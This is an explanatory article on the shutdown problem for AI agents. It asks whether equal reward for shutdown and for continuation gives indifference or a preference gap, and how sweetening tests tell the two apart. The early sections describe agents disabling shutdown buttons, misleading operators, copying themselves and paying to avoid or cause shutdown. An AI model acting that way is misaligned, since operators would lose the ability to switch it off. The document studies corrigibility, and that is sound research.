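# Indifference and preference gaps in agents trained with equal reward for shutdown and continuation

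## Two ways of having no preference

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, meaning that it ranks them as equal, or have a preference gap, meaning that it does not rank them against each other at all. Economists and philosophers use this distinction to describe people, but it also applies to artificial agents, which are computer systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. For these agents, it matters most in the choice between continuing to run and letting a human operator switch them off. A designer who wants an agent not to care about this choice might train it with the same reward for both options. It is not immediately obvious whether equal reward favours indifference or a preference gap, or whether the favoured state would stop the agent from tampering with its off-switch.

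### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the shutdown problem for agents that maximise the expected value of some utility function. *The shutdown problem* (Elliott Thornley, 2024) states it as three demands: the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. These demands conflict because an agent can achieve most goals better while it is still running. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable agent might therefore disable the button, mislead its operators or copy itself to another server. An agent that wanted to shut down could misbehave on purpose to get someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues add that any new agents that an agent builds should obey shutdown commands too.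 *Human Control* (2023) divides the problem into two decisions by the AI, one before the human gives an instruction and one after. It also distinguishes the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also covers any subagents.

Developers can now test for this in the kinds of agents that are deployed. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run of an AI agent, gives the agent a way to check that the request is valid, and records whether the agent stops or continues its task.

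We can define the terms with a much smaller agent, one that moves around a grid collecting coins. By default it shuts down after four steps, but one cell holds a button that delays shutdown by another four. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in grids like this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. If we consider only the choice about the button, the agent can either let itself shut down early (call this *s*) or press the button and continue (*l*).

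Each of these is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. A trajectory's length is the time the agent runs before shutdown, which is four steps for *s* and eight for *l*. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and it may be random. "Always press", "never press" and "press with probability one half" are all policies. In reinforcement learning, the trainer attaches numerical rewards to what the agent does, and a trajectory's *return* is the total of its rewards. Trainers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a coin collected four steps later adds only about two thirds as much to the return. Two trajectories *tie* when their returns are exactly equal, so "equal reward" for *s* and *l* has to mean equal return after any discounting.

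*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) illustrates why a tie would look like an answer to the shutdown problem. It starts from a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. Armstrong then supposes that the AI is somehow indifferent to being destroyed.

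Some made-up numbers show the attraction. Suppose *l* is worth 1 to the agent, and *s* and *l* each have probability one half if the agent doesn't interfere. If it does interfere, it loses 0.1 but can raise the probability of whichever outcome it chooses to 0.9.

- If *s* is worth 0.5, leaving matters alone gives an expected 0.75, and meddling in favour of *l* gives 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. The agent pays to avoid shutdown.
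- If *s* is worth 1.5, leaving matters alone gives 1.25, and meddling in favour of *s* gives 1.45 − 0.1 = 1.35. The agent pays to bring shutdown about.
- If *s* is worth 1, leaving matters alone gives 1 and meddling in either direction gives 0.9. The agent keeps its hands off.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version of the first two cases. An agent will take an action it would otherwise avoid if the action makes the button less likely to be pressed and the utility of shutdown is low enough, or if the action makes pressing more likely and the utility of shutdown is high enough. In their simplest model, they avoid both problems by setting the utility of shutdown equal to the most utility the agent could get with the button unpressed. Their analysis concerns the utilities an agent already maximises, whereas a trainer controls only the rewards and has to hope that the trained agent behaves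 as if it maximised them.

### Indifference and gaps

Decision theorists usually define preference in terms of a single relation, "at least as good as", also called weak preference. The options being compared may be trajectories or lotteries (probability distributions) over trajectories. For any two options X and Y, we can ask whether X is at least as good as Y and whether Y is at least as good as X, which gives four possible cases.

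| Is X at least as good as Y? | Is Y at least as good as X? | The agent's state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preference gap |

The relation is *complete* if the bottom row never occurs, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is *transitive* if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z. Thornley also assumes that how X compares with Y does not depend on which other options are available. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which goes through his assumptions one by one, calls this menu-independence. With this assumption, we can describe an agent's preferences without specifying the menu of options each time.

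Most models of choice assume both completeness and transitivity. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a typical one, which gives every option a number and counts X as at least as good as Y exactly when X's number is at least as large. But a rule can leave options unranked even when the rule and the scores are precise, as one of the paper's examples shows. The example scores each option on three criteria, with higher scores better. X counts as at least as good as Y if it does at least as well on two or more criteria, unless Y beats it by two points or more on some criterion. If the first option scores (0, 0, 2) and the second scores (1, 1, 0), the first does at least as well on only one criterion, so it fails the test. The second does better on two, but the first beats it by two points on the third, so the second fails too. Neither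 option is at least as good as the other.

The standard everyday examples come from Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem*, which proposes a solution and is separate from his 2024 article of almost the same title. Suppose someone offers you one of two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills. You are indifferent between them, since you have no preference but would prefer either envelope if it held one more dollar. Now compare a career as an accountant with a career as a clown. At some salaries you probably have a preference gap between the two, meaning that you have no preference and would still have none if the clown job paid one more dollar a year.

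Thornley admits that the career gap has limits, since most people would choose to be a clown for an extra billion dollars. A gap of this kind can persist after some improvements to one option but not others.

Thornley thinks that some preference gaps come from uncertainty but that others do not. You might be unable to rank the careers only because you do not know how either would turn out. But you might also know everything about the taste and nutritional content of two very different flavours of ice cream, have no preference between them, and still have none after a slight improvement to one. The ice cream example is persuasive, but it relies on introspection and does not refute someone who insists that there must be a hidden exact ranking of the flavours.

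### Preference as reliable choice

The definitions in the table do not show how to infer an agent's state from its behaviour. This may be tolerable for people, who can report how they compare things, but for machines Thornley defines preference by behaviour. He lists four things that a preference for X over Y might involve: a disposition to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, or to judge X better. He uses only the first, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

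Thornley and colleagues give several reasons for defining preference by behaviour. Behavioural definitions are common in decision theory. They also fit how we talk about people: we say that someone who picks X every time prefers it, but we hesitate to say so of someone who picks it 60% of the time. More importantly, the shutdown problem is about behaviour. If an agent disables its shutdown button, it hardly matters whether the agent felt happier at the prospect. The definition also serves Thornley's proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) to train agents that lack a preference between any two trajectories of different length.

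Thornley also gives a more technical reason, which is that "at least as good as" is a poor starting point here because it is complicated to define in terms of dispositions to choose. If an agent always takes X, that is good evidence of a strict preference. If it takes each option some of the time, it apparently has no strict preference, but we would expect the same behavior whether each option is at least as good as the other or neither is.

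The behavioural definition is strict. Thornley and colleagues count an agent as having a preference only if it chooses *deterministically*, so an agent that takes X 99 times in 100 lacks one. Thornley also mentions an alternative definition, under which an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would not trade either for the other. Cailloux and Destercke report another approach from Danan and Ziegelmeyer, who infer that a person cannot compare two options if the person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. An agent could easily pass one of these tests and fail the others.

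Thornley distinguishes indifference from a gap behaviourally, by looking at what happens when one option gets slightly better or worse. An agent is indifferent if every such change would create a preference, and has a gap if some would not. These definitions pick out the same agents as the table under two conditions, which he gives in a footnote. The first is that "at least as good as" is transitive. Any improvement to one of two equally good options then makes it the better one, so an agent that is indifferent by the table is also indifferent by the behavioural definition.

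The second condition is that the set of options is rich enough. Suppose that *s* and *l* are the only two trajectories, and that for some agent neither is at least as good as the other. According to the table, the agent has a gap. But no better or worse version of either trajectory exists, so every such change would trivially create a preference, and the agent counts as indifferent under the behavioural definition. To rule this out, Thornley requires that for every gap, at least one improved or worsened version of an option leaves the gap in place. When both conditions hold, the two vocabularies classify the same cases as indifference and the same cases as gaps.

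They can still differ on whether the agent lacks a preference at all. A program might settle every tie by taking the first option on its list. If *s* comes first, the program will choose *s* every time, and by the behavioural definition it prefers *s*, even though the two returns are equal and nothing else in the program favours shutdown. This is because the behavioural vocabulary describes what the agent does, including how it breaks ties.

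The opposite inference, from varied choice to a particular state, is no safer. Cailloux and Destercke quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that people facing the same two options repeatedly "often choose x in some instances and y in others". They offer this as evidence that human preferences are incomplete, but concede that it may not be strong enough, because the variation could also be explained as random fluctuation around a complete ranking.

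They put more weight on variation that follows a pattern. In one study by Tversky and colleagues, 104 people chose between two programmes for a polluted beach, and 48% took the one that would clean it completely for $750,000 a year over a partial clean-up for $250,000. Another 170 people instead named the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of them gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. Random fluctuation alone does not explain that difference. But the difference does not establish a gap in the sense of the table either, since people might have a complete ranking that shifts with how the question is asked.

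Neural networks give a further reason for caution, because the network itself is typically deterministic. It computes a set of numbers, a function turns these into probabilities, and a random draw picks the action. Thornley raises the worry that the agent's choice is therefore random only in a superficial sense. He first replies that random choice counts as a lack of preference by his definition, however the machine produces it, but he calls this reply dissatisfying. He actually needs the agent to be unwilling to give anything up to make one trajectory more likely than another, and he has a separate argument for expecting that.

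Suppose the coin-collecting agent runs ten thousand times and shuts down early in half of the runs. This result is equally consistent with an agent for which *s* and *l* are exactly equally good and an agent for which neither is at least as good as the other. Another ten thousand runs of the same choice would give a more precise estimate of the 50% but would not show which kind of agent it is.

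## Why equal reward makes an optimal policy indifferent

We cannot distinguish an indifferent agent from one with a preference gap by choice frequencies alone. But a trainer also knows which reward the agent received, and can use it to work out how that reward ranks trajectories. This ranking has no gaps, because it compares numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### The ordering that a return defines

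If R(X) is the return of a trajectory X, the training objective ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when R(X) ≥ R(Y). This ranking is complete because any two real numbers can be compared. It is also transitive, because R(X) ≥ R(Y) and R(Y) ≥ R(Z) imply R(X) ≥ R(Z). The objective is therefore indifferent between trajectories with equal returns, and it has no preference gaps because the ranking is complete.

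Each trajectory has one return, however the trainer calculates it. Discounting, a bonus for early shutdown or a penalty for pressing the button will change which trajectories have equal returns.

The same holds for lotteries if the agent maximises expected return. A policy that produces trajectories X₁, X₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has expected return p₁R(X₁) + p₂R(X₂) + …, which is also a real number. Expected return therefore gives a complete ranking of lotteries and of the policies that produce them.

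Runs that never end are an exception, because their total reward may not settle on any number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total is always at least as large. Suppose one policy's total alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, while another's stays at 0. Neither total remains at least as large as the other, so this rule leaves the policies unranked. The exception does not apply to *s* and *l*, because both end.

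### Optimal policies at a tie

Suppose now that R(*s*) = R(*l*) = 1, and that a policy picks *l* with probability p. Its expected return is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1,

whatever p is. Always shutting down early (p = 0), always pressing the button to continue (p = 1) and tossing a coin (p = ½) are all optimal. The reward gives no reason to favour any of them, and which one a trained agent ends up with depends on the learning algorithm.

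Next, raise the return of *s* by some positive amount e, and call the improved trajectory *s+*. The expected return becomes

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 + e) = 1 + (1 − p)e.

The expected reward is largest when p = 0, and every other policy earns pe less. If e is 0.001, a policy that tosses a fair coin (p = 0.5) loses only 0.0005 per episode, but it is no longer optimal. Any improvement e, however small, reduces the set of optimal policies from every value of p to p = 0 alone.

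An optimal policy is indifferent at a tie in the sense that the objective values the two trajectories equally, and if one of them improved, an optimal agent would choose it. The agent may still make the same choice every time while the tie lasts.

A designer may also find it hard to create exactly the ties they want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study a designer who starts with a set of acceptable policies and looks for a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current step. One example has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts only the policies that take different actions in the two states. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are optimal as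 well. The same problem would arise if a designer wanted an agent to press exactly one of two shutdown-delay buttons that it passes in turn, and the state did not record whether it had pressed the first.

In another example, the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states. Again, making the three acceptable policies equal would make the fourth equal too. The designer can exclude the fourth by giving action 2 a lower reward. With a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and one visit to each state, the acceptable policies get total rewards of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one gets 0, so only one of the acceptable policies is optimal. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For many of these sets, some reward ranked every acceptable policy above every other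 policy, but no reward that did so also made the acceptable policies exactly equal.

### Why no fixed reward expresses a gap

Scalar returns are completely ordered, so they rule out a preference gap. We can also prove this without using "at least as good as", which matters for anyone who defines preference by reliable choice.

Suppose an agent prefers *s+* to *s*, but has no preference between *l* and *s*, and still has none between *l* and *s+*. Suppose also that the agent's choices are optimal for some return R that stays the same from one choice to the next. Then:

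1. The agent sometimes picks *l* over *s* and sometimes *s* over *l*. Both must be optimal, so R(*l*) = R(*s*).
2. By the same reasoning for *l* and *s+*, R(*l*) = R(*s+*).
3. It follows that R(*s*) = R(*s+*).
4. If the agent prefers *s+* to *s* because of the reward, then R(*s+*) > R(*s*), which contradicts step 3.

Step 4 needs this qualification because an agent could also choose *s+* reliably through an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. In that case, the reward would not encode the preference.

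The proof does not assume that the reward is Markov. A reward that depends on the whole history can single out the agent that presses exactly one button, but it still gives each trajectory one number. Choosing the numbers more carefully does not help either. If a designer wants the agent to prefer long trajectories with more coins, the returns of those trajectories must differ, so a given short trajectory can tie with at most one of them. Thornley and colleagues point out that no real-valued utility function represents an agent with incomplete preferences as maximising its expectation.

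The proof assumes that the reward is a single number and that it is fixed across choices. Each way around the proof drops one of these assumptions.

### Lexicographic and vector rewards

A designer might replace the single number with a list of numbers in order of priority, where the first could measure safety and the second coins. A *lexicographic* comparison ranks two lists by the first entry on which they differ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) develops rewards of this kind for cases in which some outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. No scalar utility can represent that ranking, because a small enough chance of a bad outcome would always be worth taking for some gain.

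But a lexicographic ranking is still complete. If two lists agree on every entry, the options are equally good. Otherwise, the first entry on which they differ determines which option is better. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which drops the *continuity* axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Both Hausner's theorem and its extension to sequences of events in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* keep the completeness axiom.

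Under lexicographic rewards, an agent can keep a strict preference even when the other option improves, which looks a little like a gap. If *l* scores (2, 0) and *s* scores (1, 5), the agent prefers *l*, and it still does if the second entry of *s* rises to 6 or to 600. If the lists are equal, improving any entry breaks the tie.

Gaps do appear if we keep the list but drop the priorities, so that X is at least as good as Y only if it scores at least as high on *every* component. Suppose *s* scores (2, 1) and *l* scores (1, 2). Each is higher on one component, so neither is at least as good as the other. If *s* improves to (2.1, 1), it is better than before but still unranked against *l*. If it improves to (2, 2), it is better than *l*. So the gap remains after some improvements but not others, like the gap between the two careers.

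With the right components, a preference gap can persist however many coins are added. Suppose each trajectory has three scores: its coins, a 1 if it is long or a 0 if it is short, and the negative of that second score. With one coin each, *s* scores (1, 0, 0) and *l* scores (1, 1, −1). The long trajectory always scores higher on the second component and lower on the third, so *s* and *l* remain unranked even if *s* collects a hundred coins. Two long trajectories have the same scores on both of these components, so the one with more coins is better. Thornley's proposal requires this pattern. When applied to expected scores, the rule ranks two policies only if they are equally likely to produce a long trajectory.

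Such a ranking rules out policies that some other policy beats, but in this example at least one policy remains for every probability of pressing the button, and the ranking doesn't select among them. Most training methods also need a single number to increase, which they often get by adding up the components with fixed weights. With a weight of 0.5 on each component, the scores (2, 1) and (1, 2) both become 1.5, and the improved (2.1, 1) becomes 1.55. The preference gap between the first two has become a tie, which the improvement breaks. Shakerinava and colleagues note that some methods avoid combining the objectives in this way but are harder to analyse and turn into algorithms.

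*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) is more encouraging for designers. It shows that for any given set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards can characterise that set. This would cover the agent that must press exactly one of two buttons. However, the result only identifies which policies are acceptable and does not compare the acceptable ones with each other. The paper leaves general preferences among policies and trajectories to future work.

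Using several rewards does not always produce preference gaps. In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another above a threshold, and that first expected reward still ranks the policies that meet the threshold. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives violate continuity and *independence*, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option should not change how they compare, but neither violation implies that two options are unranked.

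### Sets of utility functions

Economists reached a similar rule by asking what remains of expected utility theory without completeness, the assumption that people can compare any two options. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory that parallels the standard one but drops this assumption. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) reports that he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

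Later versions of the theory replace the single utility function with a set of them. X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. If some functions give X more and others give Y more, the two options are unranked. When the set is finite, this is the same as comparing vectors component by component, with one component per function.

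The pizza example in *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay about agents made up of several smaller ones, illustrates the rule. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If the pair ranks one topping above another only when they agree, pepperoni beats mushroom, but anchovy is unranked against both. Mushroom corresponds to *s*, pepperoni to *s+* and anchovy to *l*. *Why Not Subagents?* also argues that such pairs will tend to make agreements that complete their preferences, which would be a problem for anyone relying on the preference gap.

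Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2004) that some set of utility functions exactly represents any preference relation over lotteries that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness. The possible prizes must form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. So a designer who wants preferences over finitely many trajectories that have gaps but are otherwise orthodox can always describe them with such a set. Results in this area depend on their technical conditions. Aumann (1964) published a correction because one of his original theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the ordering, or if a stronger continuity-like assumption replaces his original one.

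These theorems show that coherent preference relations with gaps exist. They don't provide a reward that produces such preferences in an agent, since the return is still a scalar if the trainer bases reward on any one function in the set or on a fixed weighted average of several.

### Rewards that depend on the menu

Another way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to keep reward as a single number but let it depend on the available options. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof compare *l* with *s* in one choice and with *s+* in another. Suppose the reward for *l* is 1 when the alternative is *s*, but 1 + e when the alternative is *s+*. Then *l* ties with both, and the agent still gets more reward from *s+* in a direct choice between *s* and *s+*. There is no contradiction, because R(*l*) no longer has a fixed value.

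The reward that Thornley and colleagues use in their gridworlds has a component of this kind. It divides the value of each coin by the largest total the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. Ignoring discounting, suppose the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one a coin worth 3. Each then pays 1. If the short trajectory's coin becomes worth 2.5, the divisor also rises to 2.5 and the trajectory still pays 1. Between two short trajectories the reward does distinguish, since taking a coin worth 2 when one worth 2.5 was within reach pays only 0.8. (The full reward, called DReST, also falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length.)

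Whether this amounts to a gap depends on which definition we use. An agent that keeps varying its choice between *l* and the improved *s+* has a gap by Thornley's behavioural test. If we instead define "at least as good as" by the returns in each menu, *l* is exactly as good as both *s* and *s+*, while *s+* is better than *s*. The relation is then intransitive rather than incomplete, so there is no gap. The two definitions give different results here because the conditions under which they match include transitivity.

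The method also keeps the returns from shutdown and continuation equal only if the divisor accounts for everything the agent can earn. If the trainer overlooks a coin, or an agent finds a way to earn more than the supposed maximum, the returns will differ.

### Completeness in the reward hypothesis

Many researchers in reinforcement learning work on the assumption that a single number is enough. The *reward hypothesis*, due to Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly what this assumes. They treat a goal as a relation "at least as good as" over probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward and a discount factor that reproduce this relation exist if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: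 completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns time, and it ensures that the value u of a history breaks down into the reward for its first step t and the discounted value of the remainder h:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Bowling and colleagues note that completeness allows indifference but not incomparability. For incomparability, they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy. Because the theorem holds in both directions, completeness is both a condition for finding a Markov reward and a consequence of using one. The theorem also applies when a designer holds the preferences and passes a reward to a separate agent, as in the shutdown problem.

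Their procedure for turning preferences into rewards could hide a gap. It compares each outcome with a reference outcome and puts it in the lower group unless it is at least as good as the reference. The procedure is meant only for preference relations that satisfy the axioms. But if someone ran it on a relation with a gap between *s* and *l*, it would rank whichever of the two was the reference above the other.

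The earlier work by Abel and colleagues leaves no more room for gaps, even though two of their three kinds of task are *partial* orderings, of policies or of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. But they count a reward as expressing a partial ordering if it gets every comparison on the designer's list right, and they place no constraint on the pairs the designer leaves out. Suppose the only comparison on the list is that *s+* is better than *s*. A reward with R(*s*) = 1 and R(*s+*) = 2 expresses the task whether R(*l*) is 0, 1 or 50. In each case the reward ranks *l* against the other two, although the designer never did.

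None of this shows that goals are complete. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take the theorem as a reason for caution, because writing down a reward function forces the goal to satisfy the axioms, which includes ranking experiences as different as a walk on the beach and breakfast. They recommend keeping scalar rewards but staying open to other ways of describing goals.

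### Optimal policies and trained networks

These results all concern the ordering an objective defines and the policies optimal for it, but a trained network may not be one of those policies. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto on this point: "Trying to maximize a quantity does not mean that that quantity is ever maximized."

Even perfect performance in training may not produce indifference. Suppose every training episode offers only *s* and *l*, each with a reward of 1. One agent is indifferent and would always choose *s+*, which has a reward of 1 + e, over *l*. Another has a preference gap and would choose each half the time. Both earn 1 in every episode, so training does not favour either agent. Their rewards differ only if training also includes choices between *s+* and *l*, where the first agent earns 1 + e and the second averages 1 + e/2.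 The argument for indifference therefore applies to agents that are optimal across a range of choices that includes such improvements. If e is 0.001, the second agent loses an average of 0.0005 in each of these choices, and training could easily stop before removing so small a loss.

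## How a small improvement separates a tie from a gap

Training penalises a preference gap only in choices such as *s+* against *l*, where the gap reduces the agent's reward. A tester can use the same choice to check whether an agent has a gap, because an indifferent agent must prefer *s+* to *l*, while an agent with a gap may still take either.

### The sweetening test

An improved version of an option is a *sweetening*, and a worsened version is a *souring*. For the coin-collecting agent, the test has four steps:

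1. Offer *s* and *l* many times, and check that the agent sometimes takes each.
2. Improve *s* to *s+*, for instance by adding a coin, and check that the agent reliably takes *s+* over *s*.
3. Offer *s+* and *l* many times, and see whether the agent still sometimes takes *l*.
4. Worsen *s* to *s−*, check that the agent reliably takes *s* over *s−*, and offer *s−* against *l*. Then improve and worsen *l* in the same way.

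Step 2 is there because some agents don't care about an extra coin at all. If the agent ignores the coin when choosing between two short trajectories, we learn nothing when it also ignores the coin in step 3.

If the agent still takes *l* even once in step 3, that shows a gap, provided that its preferences are transitive and stay the same throughout the test. If it always takes *s+*, it may be indifferent or have a gap too small for an improvement of that size to reveal. A tester should therefore start with the smallest improvement that the agent reliably responds to. Even then, the test only puts an upper limit on the size of any gap.

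Step 4 can detect gaps that step 3 misses. Suppose an agent counts X as at least as good as Y only if X scores at least as high on two separate measures. Let *s* score (2, 1.9) and *l* score (1, 2), and let each coin add 0.1 to the second score. Adding one coin to *s* raises its scores to (2, 2), so it beats *l* and the agent looks indifferent. Removing one coin from the original *s* lowers its scores to (2, 1.8), but it is still unranked against *l*, which reveals the gap.

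The number of trials matters too. An agent that takes *l* in 5% of choices will never take it in 20 trials more than a third of the time, and the tester will then wrongly record a preference. With 100 trials, the chance of that mistake is below 1%.

### Why indifference must give way

We can write X ≿ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". Suppose the agent is indifferent between *s* and *l*, so that *s* ≿ *l* and *l* ≿ *s*. Suppose also that it prefers *s+* to *s*, so that *s+* ≿ *s* but not *s* ≿ *s+*. Then:

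1. Since *s+* ≿ *s* and *s* ≿ *l*, transitivity gives *s+* ≿ *l*.
2. If *l* ≿ *s+* were also true, then *s* ≿ *l* and transitivity would give *s* ≿ *s+*, which is false. So *l* is not at least as good as *s+*.

The agent therefore prefers *s+* to *l*. With a souring, the agent instead prefers *l* to *s−*. From *l* ≿ *s* and *s* ≿ *s−* we get *l* ≿ *s−*. If *s−* ≿ *l* were also true, then *l* ≿ *s* would give *s−* ≿ *s*, which is false. Neither proof assumes completeness.

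If the agent has a gap between *s* and *l*, neither *s* ≿ *l* nor *l* ≿ *s* is true, so neither step can start. Transitivity still rules out *l* ≿ *s+*, because together with *s+* ≿ *s* it would give *l* ≿ *s*, which contradicts the gap. So after the improvement, the agent must either prefer *s+* to *l* or still have a gap between them. If it starts to choose *l* reliably after *s* is improved, its preferences have changed or are not transitive, and the tester can't use the result.

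### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that some options have no exact ranking. Ronald de Sousa presented this *small-improvement argument* in 1974, Joseph Raz treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurable options in 1986, and Ruth Chang has defended the argument at length. Luttens, van Hees and Jitendranath state it for two alternatives, x and y, where you think neither is strictly better than the other. A slightly improved version of x, called x+, is strictly better than x. If you still don't think x+ is strictly better than y, then x and y cannot be equally good, and since neither is better, completeness fails.

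Chang concludes that such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The sweetening test cannot distinguish parity from the absence of any such relation, because in both cases the agent has no preference after the improvement.

The argument shows that completeness, transitivity and your three judgements cannot all be correct, but not which of them to give up. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) therefore objects that the argument cannot count against completeness unless we have an independent reason to prefer transitivity. Someone who is sure of completeness could start from the same judgements and conclude that transitivity fails.

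The objection matters less to a designer than to a philosopher of value. If an agent sometimes takes *l* over *s+*, the designer knows that this improvement did not create a reliable preference, whichever axiom the agent violates. But which axiom it violates does matter for predicting the agent's other choices, since the designer may want to infer them by transitivity.

Luttens and colleagues conclude that the small-improvement argument need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that arguably it does so only if the underlying relation is complete. An agent with a preference gap can follow the simple rule of choosing any option that no other option beats. Offered *s*, *s+* and *l* together, it can choose either *s+* or *l*.

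### How economists read gaps from choices

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, questioned the common belief in economics that a person's choices must reveal complete preferences. Their criterion assumes that the person follows the rule just described and an observer knows every option the person might take from each menu. Three options are enough to illustrate it.

| Menu | Might take, if indifferent between *s* and *l* | Might take, if *l* is unranked against *s* and *s+* |
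|---|---|---|
| *s*, *l* | *s* or *l* | *s* or *l* |
| *s*, *s+* | *s+* | *s+* |
| *s+*, *l* | *s+* | *s+* or *l* |
| *s*, *s+*, *l* | *s+* | *s+* or *l* |

According to the criterion, a person is indifferent between two options only if they accept both or reject both whenever both are available. In the middle column, *s* and *l* pass, since the person might take either from the first menu and takes neither from the last. In the right-hand column they fail, since the person might take either from the first menu but might take *l* and never *s* from the last. Eliaz and Ok count this kind of reversal as a sign of indecision.

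The reversal violates a standard axiom, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a person might take *s* when *l* is available, the axiom requires that they might also take *s* from any menu that includes *s* and from which they might take *l*. Eliaz and Ok therefore build their theory on a weaker version of the axiom. The three-option menu gives testers a compact form of the sweetening test. If an agent sometimes takes *l* and sometimes *s+* from this menu, but never *s*, it has responded to the improvement without coming to prefer *s+* to *l*.

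In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), Georgios Gerasimou points out a weakness of the criterion. If an agent is indifferent between *s* and *l*, replacing that indifference with a gap while keeping all its strict preferences, including the one for *s+* over *l*, doesn't change its choices from any menu, because only a strict preference can remove an option. The criterion avoids this ambiguity by considering only *regular* preferences, under which some third option must distinguish any two unranked options, for instance by being better than one but not the other. Thornley's requirement that at least one improvement or worsening leaves a gap in place serves the same purpose.

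*Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that regularity does not further restrict choices. Regularity is therefore a convention about which cases to call indifference, and no set of choices from menus can disprove it.

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, looks at sequences of trades instead. Suppose an agent holds *s+* and has a preference gap between *l* and both short trajectories. It has no preference against swapping *s+* for *l*, and then none against swapping *l* for *s*, so it can end up with *s*, which is worse than *s+*. An agent that is indifferent between *s* and *l* would refuse the first trade because it prefers *s+* to *l*. It can swap *s* and *l* back and forth without losing anything. Mandler finds no behavioural difference between indifference and incompleteness in one-shot choices.

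In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), Mandler defines two options as indifferent when any option better than one is better than the other, and any option worse than one is worse than the other. The sweetening test is a search for an exception, such as an *s+* that is better than *s* but not better than *l*. An agent with a gap could trade *s+* for *l* and then *l* for *s*, ending up worse off. It could also avoid this by remembering that it once held *s+* and refusing *s*, so a refusal in the second trade doesn't show that the gap is gone.

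Gerasimou favours a criterion based on whether a person postpones the decision. In his model of *dominant choice*, a person picks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. Someone indifferent between *s* and *l* will take either, while someone with a preference gap between them defers. This difference in behaviour removes the ambiguity in Eliaz and Ok's criterion. Gerasimou's criterion would be hard to use for shutdown, because the agent in the grid shuts down after four steps if it does nothing, so deferring has the same result as choosing *s*.

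### Other explanations for a missing preference

An agent may also fail to prefer *s+* to *l* because it doesn't notice the improvement. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar, however many are already in the cup, but can easily tell a cup with 1,000 grains from a cup with none. Duncan Luce described such preferences as *semiorders* in 1956. In the simplest version, each option has a hidden value, and the agent prefers X to Y only if X's value exceeds Y's by more than a fixed threshold.

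Step 2 of the test does not rule this out. Suppose the threshold is 1, *s* is worth 10, *l* is worth 10.5 and *s+* is worth 11.2. The agent prefers *s+* to *s* because they differ by 1.2. But it has no preference between *s* and *l*, which differ by 0.5, or between *s+* and *l*, which differ by 0.7. It therefore looks like an agent with a preference gap, although its hidden values rank all three options.

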